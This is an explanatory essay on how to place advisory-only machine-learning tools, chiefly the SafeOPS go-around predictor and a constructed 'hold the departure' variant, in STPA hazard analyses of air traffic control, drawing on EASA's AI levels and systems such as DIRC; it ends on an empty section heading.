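# Modelling advisory-only machine-learning tools in hazard analyses of air traffic control

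## STPA, air traffic control and tools that only advise

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method, used to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before it is built. In older methods, such as fault tree analysis, analysts identify components that might fail and estimate how likely those failures are to combine into an accident. Analysts using STPA look for unsafe control. STPA is based on the view that accidents happen because nothing kept the system within safe limits, which can occur even when every component is working.

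Air traffic control suits such a method well because it consists largely of controllers on the ground issuing clearances and instructions to pilots, based on what they can see and hear of the aircraft. Research groups now propose giving controllers machine-learning tools, which learn from records of past flights to make predictions or recommendations. Some of these tools are advisory-only, meaning that their output affects an aircraft only if a controller chooses to act on it. Deciding where such a tool belongs in an STPA is harder than it looks.

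### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018) begin their STPA handbook with accidents in which it is hard to identify a broken part. In one, an aircraft landed on a very wet runway. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, unless certain signs, including wheel speed, showed that the aircraft was on the ground. This was meant to stop pilots from using the reversers in the air. The wheels skimmed over the water, so the pilots could not engage the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons made so far. They advocate the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim calls for some caution, but the runway example does not depend on it.

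In the first step, the analyst and the stakeholders agree on the losses they are not prepared to accept. Lives and aircraft come first, but the list can also include a mission or a reputation. The analyst then derives the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" is a hazard, even though two aircraft that come too close may well miss each other. "The radar fails" is a possible cause rather than a hazard, and the analyst doesn't identify causes until the last step. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy, in this case that aircraft keep the minimum separation.

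The second step produces a diagram called the control structure, which is built from control loops. Each loop has an STPA controller at the top, which is any person, program or organisation that makes decisions and issues control actions to meet a goal. The controlled process is below it. The controller sends control actions (commands or instructions) down to the process and receives feedback (information about the process) back from it.

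In STPA, the analyst models an STPA controller's beliefs separately from how it makes decisions. The process model is what the STPA controller believes about the process, its surroundings and the other STPA controllers. In a person, this is a mental model. The control algorithm determines which control action follows from those beliefs. In a computer it is code, and in a person it is a mixture of procedures, training and experience. Analysts separate the two because an STPA controller can make sound decisions based on false beliefs. For example, a pilot who believes that the aircraft is descending while it climbs may make a correction that would be sensible in a descent but is wrong in a climb.

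Most systems contain many such loops in a stack, where the STPA controller in one loop is the controlled process in the loop above. Vertical position in the diagram represents authority. Leveson and Thomas also allow arrows for "other information", which is neither a command nor feedback and may run sideways between STPA controllers that have no authority over each other. They warn that an arrow shows only that the design includes a means of sending something, not that anyone will send it, receive it or obey it.

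In the third step the analyst takes the control actions one at a time and looks for circumstances in which each would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a control action, given or withheld, that leads to a hazard in a stated context and a worst-case environment. There are four types, and Leveson and Thomas hold that the list is provably complete. Their example of an automatic braking system on an aircraft supplies one case of each:

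1. **Not providing the control action leads to a hazard.** The system does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.
2. **Providing the control action leads to a hazard.** The system brakes during a normal take-off.
3. **The control action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The system brakes, but too many seconds after touchdown.
4. **The control action stops too soon or lasts too long.** The system releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. This type applies only to control actions that have a duration.

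Most of the effort in writing these entries goes into the context, which must state what makes the command unsafe. No engineer would have included a command that was unsafe in all circumstances. The context must be a fact about the world ("during a normal take-off"), never a belief of the STPA controller ("when it takes the aircraft to be landing"). The crew might notice the braking and switch the system off in time, but the entry stays in the table because STPA is a worst-case method.

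In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action occurs or why a safe one is not carried out. To explain an unsafe control action, Leveson and Thomas look for a physical failure of the STPA controller, a flaw in its control algorithm, an unsafe command from another STPA controller, or a mismatch between reality and its process model, which is what it believes about the process it controls. The process model may be wrong because information was false, late or never provided by the design, or because the STPA controller misread or ignored correct information. In the other scenarios, the STPA controller gives a correct command, but a problem between it and the controlled process, such as a wiring fault or a slow actuator, prevents the command from being carried out properly. Engineers use the scenarios to derive requirements, tests and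 design changes.

### The loop from the tower to the aircraft and back

Air traffic control already works as a control loop. An air traffic controller in a tower decides that an aircraft may take off and gives the clearance by radio. The flight crew repeats it, sets the thrust and steers, and the aircraft moves. Surveillance data from radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts then show its position, altitude and speed on a screen in the tower. The crew also reports by radio, and in good weather the air traffic controller can look out of the window. All this updates the air traffic controller's mental model of the traffic, which the air traffic controller uses to decide the next clearance.

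There are two control loops here, one above the other. In the lower loop, the crew is the STPA controller of the aircraft and gets its feedback from the instruments. In the upper loop, the crew is part of the process that the air traffic controller controls. Leveson and Thomas place air traffic control above the pilots because pilots must generally obey its instructions and cannot issue instructions in return. A crew may disobey when safety requires it, and may declare an emergency, to which the air traffic controller must respond. Leveson and Thomas still count the declaration as feedback, because prompting a response does not give the crew authority over the air traffic controller.

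Tower controllers get feedback from more sources than this outline suggests. Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, went through the job task by task with air traffic controllers. Before a departure, the controller checks by eye and on the ground radar that the runway is empty, checks the electronic flight strips (the on-screen record of each flight's status) to see whether the departing crew is ready, and judges from the distance and speed of the next arrival whether there is time. After giving the clearance, the controller continues these checks and also considers wind and wake turbulence. The process model behind a single take-off clearance thus includes a forecast of what the next arriving aircraft will do, which is nearly always that it will land.

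In aviation, a "controller" is a licensed person who directs air traffic, but in STPA the word covers anything that makes decisions and issues control actions, including air traffic controllers, flight crews, autopilots and airline management. Asking whether a piece of software is a controller therefore makes sense only in the STPA sense. The full terms "air traffic controller" and "STPA controller" distinguish the two meanings.

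### SafeOPS and its go-around warning

In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing, by its own decision or on instruction, then climbs away and usually tries again. The manoeuvre is standard and safe in itself, and happens about three times in a thousand approaches. It becomes difficult when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway.

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) describes the case using procedures from Munich airport. In heavy traffic, arrivals follow one another at intervals of four to five nautical miles, and each gap has room for one departure. The departing aircraft waits beside the runway with permission to line up as soon as the first arrival has passed. Once that arrival has left the runway, the air traffic controller clears the departure for take-off, and the second arrival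 normally lands behind it. If the second arrival goes around instead, two aircraft are climbing from the same runway, with the faster one behind. At Munich, the departure route and the missed approach procedure (the published path for a go-around) both lead straight ahead and then turn left. The controller has to keep the two aircraft three nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically.

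The air traffic controller has little time to respond to a go-around, partly because the crew reports it late. A crew that breaks off a landing flies the aircraft first, navigates second and reports last. According to Humm and Abate, the report may reach the tower several tens of seconds after the go-around began. The controller may already have noticed a change of speed or descent rate on the radar screen, but the real response starts with the crew's call. The controller may then turn the arriving aircraft off its published path, or keep the departing one low or straight ahead, while also calling neighbouring sectors. In STPA terms, the feedback is delayed, and until it arrives the controller's process model still contains a landing that the crew has abandoned.

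SafeOPS, a European research project led by the Technical University of Munich from January 2021 to December 2022, set out to avoid that delay by predicting go-arounds. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the idea. A program would estimate during an aircraft's approach whether it was likely to go around, and would show the result to the air traffic controller in the tower. The project's partners collected 646 days of data from two major European airports, covering about 605,000 approaches, of which 1,883 ended in a go-around. They used these records to train a binary classifier, an algorithm that sorts each approach into one of two classes.

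The classifier uses the kind of data a tower could obtain. Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed, and airports issue routine weather reports. The project derived other inputs from these data, such as the aircraft's distance from the extended runway centreline, its energy, the time since the last departure and the number of go-arounds at the airport in the past hour. The classifier makes a prediction at fixed distances from the runway, which in the fullest version are eight, six, four and two nautical miles.

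The prototype turns an arriving aircraft's marker on the radar screen from yellow to red to warn of a possible go-around. The air traffic controllers whom Humm and Abate interviewed wanted hardly more than that. They said a percentage next to the call sign was hard to interpret and might be mistaken for part of the call sign. The prototype misses most go-arounds, so a marker that stays yellow means very little, and Beller and colleagues insist that nobody may treat it as a forecast of a landing.

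How the air traffic controller can use the warning depends on when it comes. If the departing aircraft is still beside the runway, the air traffic controller can keep it there and let the approach continue, though this leaves a gap unused if the arriving aircraft lands after all. If the departing aircraft has already lined up, the air traffic controller can withhold the take-off clearance. The departing aircraft then blocks the runway, so the air traffic controller must tell the arriving aircraft to go around, even if it would otherwise have landed. After the take-off clearance, the warning is mainly useful for preparing the arriving crew for a different missed approach path. Beller and colleagues list these as options, and the air traffic controller chooses among them.

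The only intended user of the SafeOPS concept is the air traffic controller in the tower. The concept leaves out ground and apron control, and it does not show the prediction to neighbouring sectors, although they would have to help with any go-around. It also covers only go-arounds that originate with the aircraft, because air traffic controllers have little need for a prediction of those they order themselves. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), a case study of JFK airport in New York, presents a similar tool in the hope that it will alert pilots as well as air traffic controllers. Alerting pilots would add a path that the SafeOPS control structure does not have.

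Towers already have software that warns of trouble. As Humm and Abate point out, existing conflict alerts are deterministic predictions: if both aircraft carry on as they are, they will meet at a particular place and time. A go-around warning differs because it rests on the resemblance between this approach and earlier ones, so it can be wrong even when every input is accurate and nobody changes course. *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, an article on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, therefore slightly oversimplifies when it contrasts present systems, which work with information known to be true, with predictions based on probabilities.

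SafeOPS remained at an early stage. Beller, Abate and colleagues (2023) report in *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* that the project never tested whether the classifier could run in real time. In the simulations with five air traffic controllers, the researchers wrote the predictions into the scenarios by hand. The project analysed risk using the Accident Incident Model of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, rather than STPA. Its reports therefore contain the operational detail that an STPA needs, but no ready-made control structure to which the tool could be added.

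### A variant that recommends, and the modelling question

SafeOPS only predicts go-arounds, and the air traffic controller decides what to do when one is probable. Humm and Abate describe the Tactical Controller Tool, an existing aid that checks for conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead, and note that some versions can also suggest a solution, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees to the right. A go-around tool could also suggest actions, as in the following variant, which is a constructed example and not part of SafeOPS.

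The constructed variant uses the same inputs and makes the same prediction, but it also reads from the electronic flight strips whether a departure is waiting for the same runway and which clearances it has. When the tool predicts a go-around for the next arrival and the departing aircraft has no take-off clearance yet, the tower display shows "hold the departure" beside that aircraft's call sign. This recommends that the air traffic controller withhold the next clearance the aircraft needs, whether to line up or to take off. The variant has no radio, no data link to the cockpit and no way of altering a flight strip. A controller who disagrees with the recommendation issues the clearance as usual. If the controller agrees and the departing aircraft is already on the runway, the controller must also instruct the arrival to go around, but the display does not show this instruction.

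Both tools are hard to place in the third step of STPA, in which the analyst goes through the control actions, because neither tool issues any to an aircraft. An analyst who followed the procedure literally would list the air traffic controller's clearances and the flight crew's inputs, and would have no row for the tool. The tool's errors would appear only in the fourth step, among the reasons why an air traffic controller held a false belief about an arriving aircraft. This seems reasonable for a marker that turns red, but less so for "hold the departure", which is phrased as an instruction, refers to a particular clearance and is shown to the one person with the authority to withhold it. Before listing the rows of the table of unsafe control actions, the analyst therefore has to decide whether such a tool is feedback, some other kind of information, or an STPA controller whose control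 actions go only to a human.

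## Establishing what the tool outputs and who can act on it

Before drawing the control structure, the analyst has to find out exactly what the tool shows the air traffic controller and whether anyone or anything else can act on it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests starting by asking what decision or action a system may influence and what nobody should use it for. The maker's summary may not answer these questions. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes a company on its cockpit assistant: "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That statement assigns responsibility, but the analyst also needs to know which displays, databases and radios the software connects to.

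The analysis can start with an inventory that describes each output as the air traffic controller would see it, including its wording, colour, timing and place on the display. The inventory should also include cases where the tool shows nothing. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, advise developers to explore everything a machine-learning component can output, including errors. The SafeOPS tool has four cases, because the marker can turn red or stay yellow, and the aircraft can land or go around in either case. Since the prototype misses most go-arounds, more of them follow a yellow marker than a red one.

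### How much of the decision the output contains

The table below sorts outputs by how much of the decision they leave to the air traffic controller, from the whole decision to a yes-or-no choice. The displays in it are constructed examples.

| Output type | What a go-around tool might show | What the air traffic controller still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated state | "Arrival climbing" | What this means for the departure, and what to do |
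| Prediction | "Go-around probability 70%" | Whether 70% is high enough to matter, and what to do |
| Alert | "Go-around likely", shown only above a threshold | What to do |
| Ranked options | "1. Hold the departure. 2. Plan another missed approach path" | Which option to take, if any |
| Single recommendation | "Hold the departure" | Whether to agree |
| Clearance filled in and ready to send | "Hold position", addressed to the departing aircraft, with a send button | Whether to press the button |

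The table's order follows a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 and that EASA adopts in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. In this model, a person acquires information, analyses it, chooses among alternatives and carries out the choice. Software can take over some or all of the work at each stage. The table divides the middle stages more finely because advisory tools differ most there.

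A tool can be useful if it only estimates the current state, without forecasting. Some of the intended users told the SafeOPS team that they would be happy with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had begun, because the crew reports it late. Beller and colleagues concede that such a detector would be easier to implement, economically and in regulatory terms, though in their workshops they also found benefits in knowing earlier.

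A prediction becomes an alert when it passes a threshold. SafeOPS describes its system as one that predicts go-arounds and consequently warns air traffic controllers, and a project poster recommends showing only go-arounds with a high probability. To set the threshold, the team weighed precision (the share of warnings followed by a go-around) against recall (the share of go-arounds preceded by a warning), which meant deciding how many false alarms to accept for each timely warning. The designers make that decision once, in advance, for every approach, so even a red marker reflects a small part of a decision that tower controllers used to make.

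The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, from the European programme for modernising air traffic management, gives the human a different role when a tool offers one solution instead of several options. A person who chooses from an overview of all feasible options is an "enhanced decision-maker". A person who receives one optimal solution, evaluates it and improves it where necessary is a "director", who has the final say although the automation has done all the supporting calculations. A director may have to redo some of those calculations to find a good reason to reject the solution, and in a tower there may be only a minute or two to do it.

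Changing the go-around tool's output from an alert to a recommendation takes very little engineering. The classifier and its errors stay the same, and the developers add only a simple rule and new display text. But the alert "go-around likely" predicts what the arriving aircraft will do, so it can be checked against what the aircraft does next. The alert leaves the air traffic controller to choose a response, whereas the recommendation "hold the departure" specifies one. That recommendation can be bad advice even when the arrival does go around, for instance if the warning came so early that a departure cleared at once would have been well out of the way. It is also harder to check afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the controller had cleared the departure.

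Some displays fall between the two. The message "Go-around likely, departure waiting" mentions both aircraft but no action. A red frame around the departing aircraft's flight strip contains no words, yet an air traffic controller might well take it to mean "hold". The analyst should therefore classify the display, including its position, rather than the model behind it. If the classification is unclear, a simulator session in which air traffic controllers explain what they took the display to mean is better evidence than the designer's intention.

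### Whether anyone else can act on it

To check whether a tool is advisory-only, the analyst should answer four questions by examining both the installed system and its design documents, because the tower systems may not be connected as planned.

**Does anything happen if nobody responds?** Nothing happens with the SafeOPS marker. In the constructed variant, a departing aircraft without a clearance stays where it is if the air traffic controller does nothing, as it would without the tool. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a Eurocontrol paper, describes a different kind of tool, a prototype digital assistant for remote towers from the European research project HAIKU. It relieves the air traffic controller of repetitive tasks and can take certain actions unless the air traffic controller vetoes them, so an action also goes ahead if the air traffic controller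 is briefly inattentive and misses it. In the diagram, such an assistant is an STPA controller with its own control actions, and the veto is a control action that the air traffic controller issues to the assistant.

**Does the output change anything in another system?** Suppose engineers mute conflict alerts for an arriving aircraft while the tool is showing a go-around warning for it, to spare the air traffic controller a double alarm. The tool still sends nothing to any aircraft, but a real conflict between that arrival and other traffic could now develop without a conflict alert. The diagram needs an arrow from the tool to the alerting system. Because the arrow carries a command, the tool is an STPA controller of the alerting system, whether or not it also controls the aircraft.

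Changes to flight plans and flight strips need the same attention. The constructed variant only reads the strips. If it also wrote "held" on one, everyone using that strip would see a hold that no air traffic controller had ordered. The analyst would have to draw an arrow from the tool to the flight data, and from the flight data to every person and program that uses it.

**Does the output reach pilots or adjacent sectors?** A neighbouring air traffic controller who saw the go-around warning might start moving traffic out of the way before the tower asked. The tool would remain advisory-only because an air traffic controller would still make the decision, but the diagram would need a second recipient with a separate process model. The developers of the JFK tool hope for a warning in the cockpit. A flight crew may break off a landing on its own authority, so a false warning there could cause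 a go-around before anyone in the tower had made a decision. The tool would then no longer be advisory-only in the sense used here, and the diagram would need an arrow from it to the crew.

Neither go-around tool has a send button or a data link. If the variant gained both, the air traffic controller could send the tool's text to the aircraft with one click. The air traffic controller would still issue the instruction and would still be its STPA controller, but the tool's software would become part of the path from the tower to the aircraft, which used to carry only the air traffic controller's own words. An outdated message or a wrong call sign would then be a fault on that path as well as bad advice.

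A failed test need not rule out the tool or the analysis, but the analyst then has to draw the extra path and examine whatever travels along it. Passing all four tests does not prove that the air traffic controller is free to refuse the tool's recommendations. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can give people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do so. In their account, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have the means to act on it. The four tests cover how the tool is connected, and a tool that passes them can still stop being advisory-only in practice if air traffic controllers get into the habit of accepting whatever it recommends.

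### EASA's levels of AI application

EASA divides AI applications into three levels, from assistance through human-AI teaming to advanced automation, and splits each level into two parts. Its 2024 concept paper defines the levels by the system's function and by the authority the end user retains, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the end user |
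|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, with the end user able to check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it on being alerted | Limited |
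| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable |

EASA's September 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user or being linked to decisions.

These levels come from guidance, and EASA is still preparing the binding rules. It published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act, and it sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reports that by 10 September EASA had not published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the standards to separate fields of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, with comments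 due by 12 August. The 2024 issue also limits how critical a learned component may be. For supervised learning, which SafeOPS used, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts stay out of the two most demanding software assurance levels in air traffic management.

Beller and colleagues did not classify the go-around tool on this scale during the project, but afterwards suggested Level 1B because its purpose is decision support. The 2024 concept paper, however, classifies a prediction that augments the end user's perception as 1A and reserves 1B for help in choosing among courses of action. The red marker looks like 1A on that wording. "Hold the departure" is 1B because the air traffic controller can either hold the aircraft or clear it, and two alternatives are enough. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

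Even with a firm classification, the analyst would not know how to model the tool. EASA uses the level, together with the criticality of the application, to decide how much evidence an applicant must supply. A broad category is good enough for that purpose, and 1B covers ranked options, single recommendations and even a suggested radio frequency that the end user only has to confirm. An STPA analyst may want to model these differently.

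EASA also assigns each system the highest level that its full capability reaches, and states that this level does not change during operation. A tool that showed a red marker in light traffic and "hold the departure" in heavy traffic would count as 1B in both modes, although the air traffic controller would receive a different kind of output in each. The classification also leaves out tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning. In the constructed variant, the classifier only predicts, and an ordinary rule turns the prediction into a recommendation, so an applicant could try to argue that the tool is 1A. An STPA must still include the rule, because the rule produces the words that the air traffic controller reads.

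A Level 1 label does not prove that the tool does nothing when nobody responds. In its overview, the concept paper assigns all actions at Level 1 to the end user. A later note allows a Level 1 system to carry out some actions automatically, depending on how the operator intends to use it, and adds that this is irrelevant to the level. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Levels 2B and above are more informative because the system makes decisions and acts on them, as an STPA controller does.

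### DIRC, and what is in use today

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a "digital air traffic controller" called DIRC, which is not meant to be advisory-only. It comes from LOKI, a research project on collaboration between aviation operators and AI systems, and works in the upper airspace between airports. Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025) describe its planned functions in *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*. DIRC can guide a flight through the sector, change its level and hand it over to the next sector. It can also resolve conflicts between aircraft, detect when a flight is becoming too complex for it to handle safely, and alert the human to events that need immediate intervention. It does not need approval for every action, though it can request help.

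Only DIRC's call for attention resembles the outputs of the go-around tool. To model everything else, the analyst needs control actions from DIRC to flight crews and arrows for its coordination with neighbouring sectors. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), DIRC and the human coordinate dynamically over who takes which task. Because vertical position in a control structure represents authority, the analyst would have to find out who has final authority over that division before drawing one above the other. A mistaken "hold the departure" from the go-around tool has no effect on traffic until an air traffic controller acts on it, whereas a mistaken level change from DIRC could reach the crew before any human had looked at it.

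DIRC remains a research system. Engel and colleagues report that in initial tests, one air traffic controller with DIRC managed up to 80 per cent of a sector's maximum traffic, which would otherwise have taken two people. More recently, DLR's *Smarter Skies* reports a figure of up to 125 per cent of declared sector capacity from validation exercises with European air traffic controllers. Both figures come from DLR's own work and provide little evidence about rare emergencies. For their cost estimate, Engel and colleagues assumed more cautiously that DIRC would handle 35 per cent of the workload.

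Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that today's tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do, and that no system automates the air traffic controller's decisions. Several of them work for NATS, the British air traffic control company, so they know the field, but their claim is broad, and Humm and Abate describe versions of the Tactical Controller Tool that can suggest a turn. Carvell and colleagues write that the system closest to automating decisions is Eurocontrol's ARGOS, a prototype that is not yet in operation and relies on heuristics instead of current AI techniques.

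Machine-learning tools have entered service at the information end of the scale. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists machine-learning support at Level 1A as "already existing today". Those that go further are prototypes. For example, HAIKU's remote-tower assistant is at a relatively early design stage, and licensed staff have used it in simulations. SafeOPS also ended with a prototype, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking mentions further research into whether its predictions are accurate enough to improve safety.

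Some "AI agents" on trial are not learned models. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is testing two agents on exercises adapted from the basic course for trainee air traffic controllers. Instructors grade the agents' performance in a simulated airspace. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight paths. Unlike the SafeOPS classifier, neither agent is trained on records of past flights, but this does not affect their place in a control structure. They are STPA controllers because they issue instructions to the simulated aircraft.

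## Modelling the tool as feedback or as information

Neither version of the go-around tool issues instructions to aircraft, so an analyst can try to fit it into the control structure using STPA's existing arrows for information. The analyst can place the tool on the feedback path from the aircraft to the tower, like radar, or treat it as a source of other information for the air traffic controller, like a weather service. In both models, the air traffic controller remains the only STPA controller in the tower, and the tool matters because it influences what that person believes.

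### The tool as part of the sensing path

In the feedback model, data from the arriving aircraft pass through the classifier, and the result returns to the air traffic controller as the colour of a marker. There is a good case for this model because surveillance systems already process signals heavily before displaying them, and analysts do not classify a radar tracker as an STPA controller on the basis of that processing. The SafeOPS classifier does more processing, but its output still concerns an aircraft that the air traffic controller is directing.

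The usual way of deriving feedback in STPA leads to the same model. Leveson and Thomas start from an STPA controller's responsibilities, identify the beliefs it needs to meet them, and then look for feedback that would keep those beliefs accurate. In their example, a brake computer that must pulse the brakes in a skid has to detect skidding, so it needs wheel speeds. A tower air traffic controller has to keep a departing aircraft apart from an arrival that goes around, and so needs an early idea of whether the arrival will land. The crew's radio call comes too late to provide this, but the tool can provide it earlier.

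Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, also treats decision support tools as a matter of feedback design. According to Harrington, people can usually extend a linear trend from raw data but are poor at predicting nonlinear changes and may need guidance with them. A landing approach that goes wrong in its last few miles may well involve a nonlinear change.

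Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave sensors out until the fourth step, and to label each arrow with the information it carries instead of the device that carries it. An analyst who models the tool as feedback and follows this advice draws an upward arrow from the aircraft to the air traffic controller, labels it "go-around prediction", and draws no box for the tool. The tool first appears as a component when the analyst looks for reasons the feedback might be inadequate.

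The analyst looks for those reasons by following the path from the aircraft to the screen and considering how feedback could go missing. The aircraft's broadcast may not reach the receiver, the program may have stopped, or its result may not reach the display. These cases are a problem because the marker stays yellow unless a warning arrives. Leveson and Thomas warn about STPA controllers that assume a default value when they receive no feedback, and here the display may supply that default. Unless the designers add a visible "no prediction" state, a stopped program could look the same on the screen as an ordinary approach.

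Feedback can also be wrong when no component is faulty. Leveson and Thomas describe a sensor that correctly reports a wheel speed of zero because the wheels have locked, although the aircraft is still moving. A brake computer that treats this as a sign that the aircraft has stopped will not brake. Similarly, the go-around classifier may work as designed on accurate data and turn the marker red, but the crew may still land normally. The marker may also stay yellow when the crew goes around because of something missing from the classifier's data, such as an animal on the runway.

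Delay depends on how often the tool makes a prediction. The fullest version of the SafeOPS classifier predicts every two nautical miles, which an aircraft flying at 140 knots covers in about 51 seconds. If the marker keeps its colour between predictions, the controller may be looking at one that is nearly a minute old. Harrington notes that a sensor that updates once a minute is good enough for some systems and too slow for others. It could easily be too slow for a controller about to give a take-off clearance.

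Finally, the marker may conflict with other feedback. If it is yellow and the crew reports a go-around, the air traffic controller should believe the crew. A red marker on an aircraft that looks steady on the radar screen is harder to resolve, because both may be right. Agreement can also mislead the air traffic controller. Harrington's scenarios include a person who thinks several inputs are independent when they share a source. The marker and the radar screen may both use the altitude that the aircraft broadcasts. If that altitude is wrong, the aircraft may appear too high and the marker may turn red, so the air traffic controller may count one error as two pieces of evidence.

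### Where the comparison with a sensor fails

Missing and late predictions can be analysed much like missing and late sensor readings, but wrong predictions differ from wrong readings because there is no outcome yet to check them against. An altimeter is wrong if its reading differs from the aircraft's altitude at that moment, and a second altimeter can reveal the difference. When a marker turns red four miles from the runway, the crew has neither landed nor gone around. The air traffic controller can judge whether the warning is plausible by checking whether the aircraft is high, fast or off the centreline, but cannot confirm that it is correct until the outcome is known, after the decision about the departing aircraft has been made.

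Even the outcome of a single approach is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy. If half of all red markers precede a go-around, the designers expect a landing after the other half. They can measure accuracy only over many approaches, but the air traffic controller has to decide about one.

The air traffic controller's response can also change the outcome. If the marker turns red when the departing aircraft has already lined up, the air traffic controller may hold it there and send the arrival around. The records then show a red marker followed by a go-around, and nobody can find out whether the crew would otherwise have landed. This problem does not arise with a thermometer, because its reading does not lead anyone to bring the room to that temperature.

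An analyst who uses the feedback model should label the arrow as a prediction and record which future event it predicts. A label such as "approach status" would suggest that the tool measured something about the aircraft, so the analyst might check only whether the measurement was accurate.

### The tool as a source of other information

Leveson and Thomas distinguish feedback from other information by its source. Feedback comes from the controlled process, usually through sensors, while other information may come from other processes, other STPA controllers or the environment. Both can change an STPA controller's beliefs, and *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) names both as sources of the process model. The general control loop in *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013) also has separate entries for wrong or missing external information and for inadequate or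 missing feedback.

The best argument for the information model is that much of the prediction does not come from the arriving aircraft. Besides data from the aircraft, the SafeOPS classifier uses weather reports and the number of recent go-arounds at the airport, and its output depends on its training on earlier approaches by other aircraft. The prediction resembles a weather forecast for one flight. Few analysts would call such a forecast feedback from the aircraft, even if the aircraft had reported some of the temperatures used to make it.

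In this model the tool has its own box from the second step onwards. It receives surveillance data and weather reports, and a horizontal arrow runs from it to the air traffic controller. The ordinary feedback from the aircraft has a separate arrow, so the diagram shows that the controller still has the radar screen and the crew's reports when the tool is wrong or switched off.

The analyst then lists the beliefs that the output could change. Leveson and Thomas include beliefs about the present state of the process, future behaviour, sensors and other STPA controllers. The table below uses variables constructed for the SafeOPS marker. Its last column gives the change in belief that a red marker justifies, which may be smaller than the change the marker causes.

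| Process-model variable | What the air traffic controller might believe | What a change from yellow to red justifies |
|---|---|---|
| State of the arriving aircraft | Steady, too high or too fast, already climbing | No new belief about position or speed, but a reason to check both |
| What the arriving crew will do | Land, go around, uncertain | A go-around is much more likely, but a landing is still possible |
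| State of the runway | Empty, departure lined up, departure rolling | No change, though the runway's state now limits the possible responses |
| Reliability of the tool | How often a go-around follows a red marker | No change until the outcome, then a small one |
| Meaning of a yellow marker | "It will land", "there is no warning", "the tool is off" | The tool was working for this aircraft when the marker changed |
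| What neighbouring sectors know | Aware or unaware of a possible go-around | No change, because they cannot see the marker |

Suppose the marker turns red when an arrival is four miles out and a departing aircraft is waiting beside the runway. The air traffic controller now expects a go-around, checks the arrival's speed and height, and may find that it is too fast. This changes the controller's belief about the aircraft's state, but the information comes from the radar screen, not the marker. The controller checks that the runway is empty and keeps the departing aircraft where it is. If the crew then lands, the controller may trust the next red marker less. The colour change has thus affected at least three beliefs, some only after a delay.

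The warning could also change beliefs that it has no bearing on. The air traffic controller might take red to mean that the arrival is already climbing, or assume that the neighbouring sector has seen the warning too. A more dangerous mistake would be to conclude that the arrival won't need the runway and let a vehicle cross it. If the crew then lands, the false warning has contributed to a runway collision hazard, even though the tool was meant to keep two climbing aircraft apart. An analyst who recorded only whether the controller expected a go-around could easily miss this.

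The yellow marker needs its own variable because it is on the screen nearly all the time. A hypothetical example shows how little information it gives. At the rate found in the SafeOPS records, about 31 of 10,000 approaches would end in a go-around. If the tool turned the marker red for 20 of these approaches and ten of those aircraft went around, a red marker would raise the probability of a go-around from about 0.3 per cent to 50 per cent. The other 21 go-arounds would be among the 9,980 approaches with a yellow marker, so yellow would lower the probability only to about 0.2 per cent, and an air traffic controller without the tool would have almost as much reason to expect a landing.

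The constructed variant needs at least one more variable, the air traffic controller's beliefs about the available responses. "Hold the departure" implies that a go-around is likely, that the departing aircraft has not yet been cleared, and that withholding clearance is right. The air traffic controller may accept all three, although the classifier's prediction supports only the first.

### How France and Harrington describe beliefs

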